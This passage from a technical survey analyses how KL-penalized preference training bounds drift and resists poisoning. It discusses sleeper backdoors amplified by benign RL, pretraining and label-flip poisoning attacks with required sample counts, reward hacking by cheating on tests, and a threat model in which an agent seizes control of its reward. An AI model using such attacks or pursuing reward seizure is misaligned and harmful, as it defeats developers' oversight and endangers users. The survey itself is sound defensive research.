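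Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. For example, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping does little harm in some other settings, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. In preference training, limiting the reward to any finite range R removes the heavy tail, but a useful cap on the odds of a rare behavior also requires R to be small compared with β. Clipping scores to a range of 10 points would remove the heavy tail, but at β = 0.1 it would leave R/β at 100, which is too large for a useful cap.

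## When the reference model is a poor anchor

A limit on drift protects users only if the reference model behaves well. Developers have some reason to expect this, because a language model learns by imitating human writing, and most people would never do the things developers fear. Cohen and colleagues examined whether this reasoning holds when the reference model only imitates trustworthy people and reinforcement learning pushes against the penalty for drifting from it.

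### Closeness to an imitation

Training the reference model on text from trusted people, whose policy is τ, makes KL(τ ‖ π_ref) small, and the KL penalty makes KL(π ‖ π_ref) small. The developer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but this doesn't follow. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

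Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose the people never take a certain action, while the reference model and the trained model both take it 5 percent of the time. Then KL(τ ‖ π_ref) is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is zero. But KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the trained model sometimes takes an action that the people never take. Lowering the 5 percent brings KL(τ ‖ π_ref) closer to zero, but KL(π ‖ τ) stays infinite as long as the probability is above zero.

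The gap can be large even when no probability is exactly zero. Suppose people would do some harmful thing one time in a billion and the imitation does it one time in 10,000. This error adds only about 0.0001 nats to KL(τ ‖ π_ref), so training on human text barely discourages it. But making the behavior certain requires a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the reference, compared with 20.7 nats from the human distribution.

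### A cheap switch after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the data and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then shifts weight toward the programs that predicted the data well. No real computer can run it, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

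For every program in this mixture, the mixture also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum possible reward. The variant needs Δ extra bits of code to describe the event, the reward, the target level of reward and a search for good actions, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. No amount of data from before E can separate the two programs, so when E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-maximizing behavior.

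A policy that switches to such behavior at that moment therefore has a log-ratio of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over its whole future. If 20 extra bits were enough, the log-ratio would be at most about 14 nats. This bound is the same however long the behavior lasts, even if the trusted people would never act that way. Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent that gets maximal reward by seizing control of how people reward it.

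More training data barely helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in Δ. A longer history only uses up some of the simple events, so the simplest one still to come takes more bits to describe. That number of bits provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that a moment such as step 10^100 has a very short description, and there is always another such moment ahead. Similarly, self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

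Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. Under a limit on this distance, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL limit at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

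The theorem covers any computable reward, including one that an attacker shaped, but the switch requires more divergence from the reference model when the reward has a long description. In the theorem's setting, the agent observes its reward directly and the description is just "add up the rewards". The reward model in preference training has billions of parameters, so the switch requires little divergence only if some short rule captures most of what the model rewards, as it may when an attacker has taught the model to favor one phrase. The theorem also counts divergence over an agent's entire lifetime, while most preference training penalizes each response separately.

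### Evidence from the silent teacher

The chat experiment with Mixtral, in which agents playing a teacher learned to say nothing, tested this argument. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more rewarded replies.

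GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the unmodified reference model's teaching as better than that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7 percent of comparisons, and better than that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7 percent. It also rated the reference model's behavior as more complex and unpredictable in 71 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 96 percent with the 20-nat agents. The larger budget therefore led to simpler and worse behavior, even though no attacker was involved.

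An agent allowed to move 10 nats from the model can make a behavior certain even if the model gives it only a one-in-22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agents, which stayed within 10 nats of the model, were more than 10 nats away from the people behind the training text. This is a guess, since nobody can calculate how likely those people were to behave this way.

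The experiment supports most of the argument, but not the theorem's requirement that the behavior be simple *because* it maximizes reward. Silence was simple, and the reference model readily continued it, but its simplicity didn't come from maximizing reward. In the abstract of the conference version, Cohen and colleagues concede that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. That judgment dates from 2024 and concerns an older model, so it gives little reassurance about stronger ones. The abstract also describes all leading language models as KL-regularized, which is out of date too, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as recent exceptions.

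### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a "pessimistic" imitator as the reference instead. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the trusted people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help.

For example, suppose two explanations are equally plausible. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 60, 39 and 1 percent, and the other gives them 50, 50 and 0 percent. An ordinary imitator averages the two and takes C 0.5 percent of the time, so a KL budget of 5.3 nats would allow a policy that always takes C. The pessimistic imitator takes A 50 percent of the time and B 39 percent, and asks for help the remaining 11 percent. Because it never takes C, no finite KL budget allows a policy that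 does.

If the set contains the correct explanation, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Then KL(π ‖ imitator) is at least KL(π ‖ τ), so a budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. The set contains the correct explanation at all times with probability 1 − δ′ if the developer sets the inclusion threshold below δ′ times the correct explanation's starting weight.

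Help requests become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. This still allows many requests. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

Nobody knows how to run this imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss the explanation that matters. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) points out that when abstaining is one of the policy's actions, the training signals from the reward and the KL penalty can vanish together, so the penalty may fail to pull the policy back.

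Staying close to a reference model also limits what an AI can do. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan stops working when you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. People can reward a chess win or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps. Another commenter replied that rewards don't always extend to new situations either. Cohen and colleagues themselves promise only decent superhuman performance.

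Later work keeps the idea of asking for help and drops the KL constraint. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar situations. The paper proves that the agent's shortfall in reward and number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

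*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a very large loss as possible. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimization never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has triggered it. This result is also purely theoretical, and the agent is only as safe as its mentors.

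*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related but more practical algorithm. It draws a response from one of k models at random, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that response, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and the developer doesn't need to know which models those are. For example, if three of five models each show an unsafe behavior once in a million responses, the algorithm with s = 3 and R = 10 shows it at most once in 100,000. The algorithm abstains often when the models' likely responses overlap little, which can happen even with harmless models.

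### The unknown rate of a rare behavior

The event-probability bound and the odds cap both depend on δ, the reference model's rate of misbehavior, which developers seldom know. Sampling gives only a rough upper limit. If n responses to a prompt contain no instance of the behavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

| Responses sampled, none showing the behavior | Highest plausible rate | Ceiling after training, R/β = 10 |
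|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 40% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 2.2% |

*Own calculation from the odds cap.*

We can calculate the exact probability that a language model assigns to a particular text, but a behavior can take countless forms, so we have to estimate its probability from samples. These samples have to come from the same prompt, since an average over many prompts can hide a high rate of the behavior on a few.

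Even a known, low rate of bad responses in the reference model can grow when the feedback is uncorrupted. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the exact solution of KL-penalized training keeps the relative odds of any two equally rewarded responses the same as in the reference model. For example, a reference model might pass a programming test honestly 3 percent of the time and by cheating 1 percent of the time, with equal reward for both. If training makes the model pass almost always, cheating will rise to about a quarter of its answers.

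In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger rise. Before reinforcement learning on clean data, their two models contacted an attacker's server in at most 0.2 percent of responses. Afterward, the rate was 40 to 98 percent on prompts like those in training and 13 to 30 percent on unfamiliar ones. The behavior spread because it led to more correct answers and therefore more reward. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the behavior didn't appear during the first 144 steps of training, but its rate was near 100 percent by step 300.

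Qwen3-8B was trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, R/β is 25, and the odds cap allows a 70-billion-fold increase. Going from 0.2 to 98 percent requires only about 6 nats of KL divergence, which would incur a penalty of about a quarter of a point. Lai and colleagues also tried a starting model with a weaker version of the planted behavior, and the same training did not amplify it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behavior the model produces, so a low δ offers some practical protection, but not finding the behavior in a test doesn't show that δ is low enough.

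### Poison in the reference model

An attacker may also corrupt the reference model before preference training begins, by publishing text that ends up in its pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text, yet they were no better protected. Dilution may therefore help much less than the falling percentage suggests. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behavior.

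Ordinary preference training may leave such behavior in place. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the models' pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts on a triggered prompt produced the harmful command. With a trigger that can occur in normal use, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model, the largest, was 92.0 percent after instruction training, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With a rare trigger, the final rate was 10.5 percent. Success rates rose with model size for both triggers. On ordinary test prompts, the poisoned models never produced the command and performed about as well as clean ones.

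A model that stays close to a poisoned reference model keeps the attacker's behavior on triggered prompts, and a strict KL limit can prevent further training from removing it. If the reference misbehaves in 90 percent of its responses to a triggered prompt, even perfect feedback can't bring the rate below 31 percent under a limit of 1 nat. Reducing it to 0.1 percent requires a limit of at least 2.3 nats. Consensus sampling could help if the attacker had poisoned only a few of the models, but models that learned from the same web pages may all be poisoned in the same way.

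### When the reference moves

A developer who retrains a model in rounds often makes the latest model the new reference. Each round then starts with a divergence of zero, however far the model has already moved from the original reference. How much of the original guarantee remains depends on the kind of limit placed on divergence.

Log-ratio caps add up. The log-ratio between the final model and the first is exactly the sum of the log-ratios from each round, so a cap of c nats per round gives at most Tc nats after T rounds. For the exact solution of KL-penalized training, the policy after T rounds is

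π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β),

where π_0 is the original reference and r₁ to r_T are the rewards used in the rounds. Using the same reward T times is therefore equivalent to training once with β divided by T. If R/β is 2, each round can multiply the odds of a behavior by 7.4. After five rounds a one-in-a-million behavior can reach 2.2 percent, and after ten rounds 99.8 percent.

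KL budgets don't add up this way, because the triangle inequality fails here too. The table shows a one-in-a-million behavior over three rounds, each with a budget of 1 nat from the previous model.

| Round | Highest rate of the behavior | KL from previous model | KL from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 68% | 1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.4 | 13.8 |

*Own calculation, in nats.*

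A single round with a budget of 2 nats would have let the behavior reach only 18 percent. The first round makes the behavior common enough that the second can raise it much further within its own budget. For rarer behaviors, the total KL divergence after two rounds is larger, and the budgets alone do not bound it. A developer who wants to limit the total has to keep measuring it from the original reference.

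Retraining in rounds also suits adaptive attackers, and Bose and colleagues certify a limit on the damage such attackers can do. In their framework, a learner with parameters θ receives one record z at a time and updates to new parameters θ′. The certificate limits the average loss over the long run:

average loss ≤ max over all θ and z of { loss(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }.

Here λ can be any function that assigns a number to the learner's state, and E is the average over whether the next record is honest or poisoned. If the loss plus the expected change in λ never exceeds B, then the long-run average loss can't exceed B, because the changes in λ cancel out over time. The attacker's strategy doesn't appear in the bound, so it covers adaptive attackers. It is hard to find a λ that gives both a low B and a maximum that one can compute. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions.

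For linear image classifiers with 1 to 5 percent of the records poisoned, the losses under three kinds of attack stayed below the certified limits. A simple reward model was also tested on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. The model used a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model, to predict how helpful or correct a response was. Poorly chosen training settings left the model vulnerable, according to both the certificate and actual attacks, and the certificate helped to find better settings.

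One defense is a penalty that pulls the parameters toward zero at every step. Unlike a refreshed reference model, this anchor never moves, so an attacker can't shift it over many rounds. But the certificate covers the average error of a linear model, and a developer would need a further proof to bound the behavior of a policy trained on the model's scores.

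## How far a fraction of corrupted preferences can move a KL-regularized model

A poisoned or carelessly built reference model weakens every guarantee that measures distance from it. A distance-from-clean guarantee instead limits how far the trained model can be from the one that honest labels would have produced. KL-penalized training provides this guarantee if corruption can change the fitted reward only slightly.

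### From a changed reward to a changed policy

Suppose a developer trains twice with the same reference model and the same β, first on clean preferences and then on corrupted ones. Call the fitted rewards r and r′ and the resulting policies π and π′, and let the two rewards differ by at most Δ points on every response to a prompt. The closed form gives

π′(y|x) / π(y|x) = exp((r′(x, y) − r(x, y))/β) · Z(x)/Z′(x).

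The first factor is at most e^(Δ/β). Z(x) and Z′(x) are sums whose matching terms differ by at most the same factor, so their ratio is at most e^(Δ/β) as well. The log-probability of every response therefore changes by at most 2Δ/β:

|log π′(y|x) − log π(y|x)| ≤ 2Δ/β.

The odds of any behavior also change by at most a factor of e^(2Δ/β). In the earlier example of a factual question, clean training with β = 1 left the false answer with a probability of 2.0 percent. If corruption can shift every score by half a point, in the worst case it raises the false answer's score and lowers the other two, increasing that probability to 5.4 percent. With β = 0.1, the same shift could multiply the false answer's odds by 22,000.

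The KL divergence between the two policies is smaller than this cap when the cap is small. Hoeffding's lemma bounds KL(π′ ‖ π) by (2Δ/β)²/8, so a cap of 1 nat on every log-ratio limits the divergence to 0.125 nats.

The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so this guarantee doesn't depend on how good the reference is. The penalty helps here by making the policy less sensitive to the reward.

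### The exponential mechanism with unequal starting weights

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, picks an option with probability proportional to exp(ε · u/(2Δ)). Here u is the option's score, and Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change any score. With β = 2Δ/ε, this is the exact solution of KL-penalized training with a reference model that makes every response equally likely.

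Zhang and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee still holds when the starting weights are unequal. Their lemma states that, for any reference model, one response sampled from the KL-optimal policy is ε-differentially private with ε = 2Δ/β. The proof applies the calculation above to two datasets that differ in one record. Sampling the response provides the randomness, so the developer doesn't have to add noise. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) do add noise in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, by randomizing each label before the learner sees it.

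### How far one label can move the fitted reward

To bound Δ, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed function that returns a vector of d features with length at most 1, and θ is a vector of d weights with length at most B. A developer gets such a reward by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. The length limits keep all rewards between −B and B. With B = 1, the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2, which corresponds to 88 percent agreement among raters.

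In the fitted model, the pairs' pushes on θ cancel. Let v be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and let z be the preferred response's fitted lead. The pair pushes θ along v with strength 1 − σ(z). If the pair is flipped, it pushes in the opposite direction with strength σ(z). These strengths add up to one, so a flip changes the total push by exactly v, however large the lead was. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that a flip in DPO with log-linear policies similarly shifts the gradient by β times v, whatever the current parameters. The trimming defense of Yang and colleagues relies on the same fact.

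After the flip, θ has to move until the pushes cancel again. It moves further when the loss has little curvature, meaning that the pushes change slowly as θ moves. One-sided preferences are one cause of low curvature. Each pair contributes σ(z)σ(−z) to the curvature, where z is one response's lead in score over the other. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and falls toward zero as the lead grows. Because no lead exceeds 2B, the contribution is at least 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)), or 0.105 for B = 1.

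The other cause is poor coverage. Zhang and colleagues assume that, along every direction in feature space, the squared feature differences of the n pairs add up to at least n/(k₁d). If all the feature differences have length 1 and point evenly in all d directions, k₁ is 1. A larger k₁ means that some direction gets less than that even share.

Under these assumptions, the paper's result is that flipping one label changes any response's log-probability by at most

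(2 + 2e^(2B)) · k₁ · d / (nβ).

With B = 1, k₁ = 1, ten features, 10,000 pairs and β = 1, this is 0.017 nats per label.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that allows larger changes in the rewards of some responses, provided the policy rarely gives those responses. Their algorithm makes such responses rare by subtracting a larger penalty from the rewards of poorly covered responses. The guarantee's failure probability δ is proportional to the number of possible responses, which makes the guarantee useless for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^2349 responses of 500 tokens, so the penalty on poorly covered responses would have to exceed the penalty on the best-covered one by more than 5,400β points just to bring δ below 1.

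### From one flip to a fraction of the data

Flipping k labels one at a time turns the clean dataset into the corrupted one. If each flip changes a log-probability by at most ε, all k flips change it by at most kε. Privacy researchers call this group privacy.

The argument needs the same ε at every step, and ε depends on coverage. Flipping a label reverses the sign of v but leaves its square unchanged, so every dataset between the clean and corrupted ones has the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues confirm this in their appendix, where the coverage penalty is identical for two datasets that differ only in a label. The same ε therefore applies to each flip, and the constants add. A developer can also measure coverage on the corrupted dataset, without any clean data.

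If an attacker flips a fraction α of the labels, then k = αn, and the bound becomes

α · (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k₁ · d / β.

The number of pairs cancels, so more data tightens the bound only if it lowers the fraction of corrupted pairs. With the numbers above, 100 flipped pairs among 10,000 give a bound of 1.68 nats, and 100 among a million give 0.017 nats.

With 1 percent corruption and β = 1, the bound is 1.68 nats, so corruption can multiply any response's probability by at most about 5. At β = 0.1, the bound is 16.8 nats, a factor of 19 million. The bound at β = 0.1 is useless as a certificate, because a behavior that appears in one in a million of the clean-trained model's responses could become usual after training on corrupted preferences.

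### Checking the constant

The published constant is too small for the paper's own assumptions. Their lemma gives 2Δ/β, but the theorem for preference training leaves out the factor of 2. The proof also treats v as having length at most 1, although two feature lists of length 1 can differ by 2. Deriving the bound directly from the change in the total push gives

4 · (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)) · k₁ · d / (nβ)

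for each flip. At B = 1, this is about 2.3 times the published value, so 1 percent corruption gives 3.8 nats instead of 1.68. The published figure for B = 1 is safe if no training pair has a feature difference longer than 1.

The problem shows up in a simple dataset. Suppose ten topics each supply a tenth of the comparisons, and each topic has its own feature, equal to 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. On the first topic, 88 percent of honest raters prefer a careful answer to a reckless one, and on the other nine they split evenly. Here B = 1, d = 10 and k₁ = 1/4. An attacker flips 1 percent of all labels, all on the first topic, which reduces support for the careful answer from 88 to 78 percent. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model's probability of giving the reckless answer rises from 12 to 22 percent, a log-ratio of 0.61 nats. This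 exceeds the published formula's bound of 0.42 but is within the direct formula's bound of 0.95.

The example also shows why the bound grows with the number of features. An attacker who controls 1 percent of all labels can control 10 percent of the labels on one of ten equally sized topics, or all of the labels on one of a hundred.

| Share of all labels flipped | Fitted lead of the careful answer | Reckless answer, β = 1 | Reckless answer, β = 0.1 |
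|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 1% | 1.27 | 22% | 3 in a million |
| 3% | 0.33 | 42% | 3.7% |
| 5% | −0.49 | 62% | 99.2% |

*Invented numbers; own calculation. All flips fall on one topic out of ten.*

A small β amplifies the effect of both corrupted and honest feedback. While the careful answer scores higher, the model with β = 0.1 gives the reckless answer far less often than the model with β = 1, but it gives that answer much more often once the attacker reverses the lead. The bound of 2Δ/β covers only the effect of corruption. If the careful answer leads by g points before corruption, and corruption changes no score by more than Δ, the odds of the reckless answer are at most e^(−(g − 2Δ)/β) times its odds under the reference model. A stronger penalty therefore lowers this limit only when 2Δ is larger than g.

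### Comparison with a cap that ignores the attack budget

All rewards lie between −B and B, so by the earlier cap for bounded rewards, the clean-trained model and the corrupted one are each within 2B/β nats of the reference model on every response. The two models are therefore at most 4B/β nats apart on any response, even if an attacker wrote every label. The privacy argument is informative only when it gives a bound smaller than 4B/β.

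| Labels flipped | β | Published constant | Direct derivation | Attacker writes every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.68 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 16.8 | 38 | 40 |

*Largest change in a response's log-probability, in nats, for B = 1, k₁ = 1 and d = 10; own calculation.*

At 1 percent corruption, the direct bound is barely better than assuming that the attacker controls everything. The penalty strength plays no part in this comparison, because both bounds are proportional to 1/β. The privacy argument gives the smaller number only if

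α < B / ((2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)) · k₁ · d),

which is 1.05 percent in this example.

Real reward models have far more than ten features. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, used three language models with 3,072 to 5,120 features and three public preference datasets with 3,820 to 160,800 pairs. For 4,096 features and the largest dataset, with k₁ = 1 and B = 1, the privacy argument stops being informative after four flipped labels. On the smallest dataset, the models had more features than training pairs, so some directions have no coverage and the bound is infinite.

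A larger B weakens the direct bound. Allowing a three-point lead, which corresponds to 95 percent agreement, requires B = 1.5. The direct bound for ten features and 1 percent corruption then rises to 8.9 nats at β = 1, above the 6-nat bound that holds for any amount of corruption.

The proof requires both the true weights and the fitted weights to have length at most B. The developer can enforce this limit on the fitted weights by constraining the fit, and the direct derivation still holds.

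A developer could also make the bound independent of the number of features by adding a penalty of (ρn/2) · ‖θ‖² to the reward model's loss. This guarantees a curvature of at least ρn in every direction, and the bound becomes 4α/(ρβ). With ρ = 0.1 and β = 1, the bound for 1 percent corruption is 0.4 nats. But the penalty limits the effect of corrupted feedback by shrinking the effect of all feedback, including honest feedback. If the data covered 4,096 topics of equal size, the same penalty would shrink an honest two-point lead on one of them to about 0.004 points.

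### Inserted pairs, inexact training and repeated sampling

An inserted pair adds new features as well as a label, so unlike a flip, it changes the coverage. The direct derivation still works because it uses only the coverage of the final dataset. The multiplier of k₁d/(nβ) is 4(1 + e^(2B)) for each inserted pair, or about 34 at B = 1, compared with 38 for a flip. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, inserted pairs also change the coverage penalty, which adds a term that shrinks faster than 1/n.

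An attacker who inserts pairs can choose a direction in which honest data is scarce, such as prompts that contain a trigger phrase. If the attacker's pairs supply all the coverage in that direction, the bound always exceeds 4B/β and so gives no guarantee. Measured coverage can therefore seem sufficient when much of it came from the attacker, and the developer has to compare it with the number of pairs the attacker might have inserted.

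The guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Zhang and colleagues show that if training ends at a policy whose log-probabilities are all within ξ nats of the optimum, the bound grows by 2ξ, once for the clean run and once for the corrupted one. The limit on the error has to hold for every response, not only on average.

Repeated sampling weakens privacy much more than it weakens protection against poisoning. The privacy guarantee covers a single sampled response. Each further response reveals more about the labels, so after T responses the guarantee weakens from ε to Tε. At 0.017 nats per label, 1,000 responses bring the total to about 17. A tighter bound, which allows a small failure probability, grows roughly with the square root of T while ε is small. With a failure probability of one in a million, it gives a total of about 3. Methods that add noise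 during training can make the whole policy private, so that drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues present their own result as a weaker notion of privacy that doesn't change the algorithm or its performance.

The usual concern in poisoning is how often the model misbehaves, and the cap limits that rate on every query because it applies to the policy itself. If the clean-trained model misbehaves once in a million responses and the cap is 1.68 nats, the corrupted model does so at most about five times in a million. Over 10,000 queries, the expected number of bad responses rises at most by the same factor, from 0.01 to about 0.05. The caps multiply only when the harm requires several bad responses together. If an agent causes damage only by taking ten bad steps in a row, the probability of that sequence could rise by a factor of e^16.8.

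### What an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy

To bring the model to a chosen target policy π†, an attacker has to make the reward equal β times the target's log-ratio from the reference, up to a constant for each prompt. This follows from solving the closed form for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO. A one-in-a-million response that reaches even odds with a reward lead of 1.4 points at β = 0.1 therefore needs a lead of 13.8 points at β = 1, which suggests that a stronger penalty makes attacks harder.

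Nika and colleagues work out the number of inserted pairs for linear rewards and log-linear policies. When each prompt gets a single response, their result for KL-penalized RLHF is that an attacker can succeed with a number of pairs of the order of

β² · (KL(π† ‖ π_ref) − ε′)² / (s² G²) + n̄/s⁴.

Here n̄ is the number of honest pairs, ε′ is the distance from the target that the attacker will accept, s measures the honest data's coverage in the direction it covers least, and G measures how much the features of the target's responses differ from those of the policy the attack produces. The first term grows with the squares of the penalty strength and the target's divergence from the reference. The second grows in proportion to n̄.

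A simpler version of their bound uses L, the length of the weight vector that makes the target optimal. Under this version, (λL² + 2n̄L)/0.278 corrupted pairs are enough, where λ is the weight of a squared penalty in the reward fit and n̄ is the number of honest pairs. With λ = 1, L = 2 and no honest pairs, that is 15 corrupted pairs. Doubling β doubles L for the same target and raises the number to 58. With 10,000 honest pairs and the original β, the number is about 144,000.

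These numbers are upper bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs. They prove that an attack with 144,000 pairs can succeed, but they don't rule out success with 50. A certificate requires a lower bound, a number of pairs below which every attack fails. An upper bound therefore can't show that an attacker "needs to append numerous poisoned preference pairs", which is how Yang, Xu and Lai describe the finding of Nika and colleagues.

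Nika and colleagues do prove a lower bound for DPO. For a negligible tolerance, the attacker needs at least about

λ · ‖θ† − θ_ref‖² / 0.278 − n̄

pairs, where θ† and θ_ref are the parameters of the target and the reference. The bound subtracts every honest pair, as if each one already helped the attacker. It becomes empty once the honest dataset is large. For example, taking a one-in-a-million response to near certainty (999,999 in a million) can require a parameter distance of only 13.8. With λ = 1, the bound is then 686 minus n̄, so it certifies nothing for a dataset with more than 686 honest pairs. Nika and colleagues argue that the condition isn't restrictive, because attackers' targets usually lie far from the reference. But with 10,000 honest pairs, the parameter distance would have to be above 50.

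The penalty strength β doesn't appear in this lower bound. The protection comes from λ, the weight of an additional term that pulls the parameters toward those of the reference. The standard DPO loss has no such term (λ = 0), so the bound disappears. The paper also concludes that DPO stays closer to the reference under attack than RLHF does, especially for distant targets. That conclusion rests on the same bound, so it has the same limits.

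Nika and colleagues left label flips to later work, and Yang, Xu and Lai prove a lower bound on how many an attacker needs. The flips have to cancel g†, the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target policy. Each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. Yang and colleagues suggest that a smaller β may therefore require more flips. This holds if g† is fixed, but g† also contains a factor of β, except in the part that comes from the λ term. Without that term, the factor cancels the β in the denominator, and a larger β requires more flips.

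In the example with ten topics, suppose the attacker wants the model to give the reckless answer 90 percent of the time. With λ = 0 and honest labels split evenly on the other topics, the attacker has to flip 78 percent of the topic's labels at β = 1 and 44 percent at β = 0.1. With almost no penalty, the attacker still has to flip 38 percent, because most of the labels have to favor the reckless answer. A very strong penalty raises this to 88 percent, which means flipping every honest label that favors the careful answer. The penalty can therefore increase the number of labels the attacker has to flip by a factor of about 2.3 at most.

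A lower bound on the number of preference flips needed to reach one target policy isn't a certificate, because the attacker may choose another harmful policy that takes fewer flips. The developer would need the smallest number of flips that could produce any policy that counts as harmful.

Kusaka and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on the number of flips needed to impose a chosen reward. Their idealized analysis assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously and that the reward model fits those probabilities exactly. In tests on synthetic data, the lower bound was a quarter to a third of a close overestimate of the number of flips actually needed. When a dataset has many more pairs than features, many different sets of flips lead to the same fitted reward, so an attacker may need far fewer flips than a simple count suggests. Starting from an existing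 attack that flipped 5 percent of the labels, Kusaka and colleagues needed 20 to 30 percent fewer flips on a dataset with 160,800 pairs and 8 to 13 percent fewer on one with 73,907. The smaller attacks still achieved the goal of making the models' answers longer, though the effect was weaker on the larger dataset.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to the reward model never reduces the number of corrupted labels needed to impose a given reward. This is compatible with the bound of Zhang and colleagues, which gets worse as the number of features grows, because the two results concern different attackers. Kusaka and colleagues consider an attacker who wants one particular reward function on all responses, so more features mean more conditions for the attack to meet. The bound of Zhang and colleagues has to cover an attacker who targets a single prompt, and more features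 can leave fewer honest labels to offset the corrupted ones there.

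## Whether real training delivers what the theory assumes

The caps on odds and log-ratios hold at the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. No training run quite reaches that optimum, and several popular methods aren't designed to reach it. Some of these departures loosen a bound only slightly, but others remove the penalty in the very places an attacker would target.

### What β does in direct preference optimization

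With unlimited data that covers every response, DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalized training. But its loss contains no KL divergence. For each preference pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is β times the amount by which the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's. A response's log-ratio is the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. No other response's probability appears in the loss for that pair.

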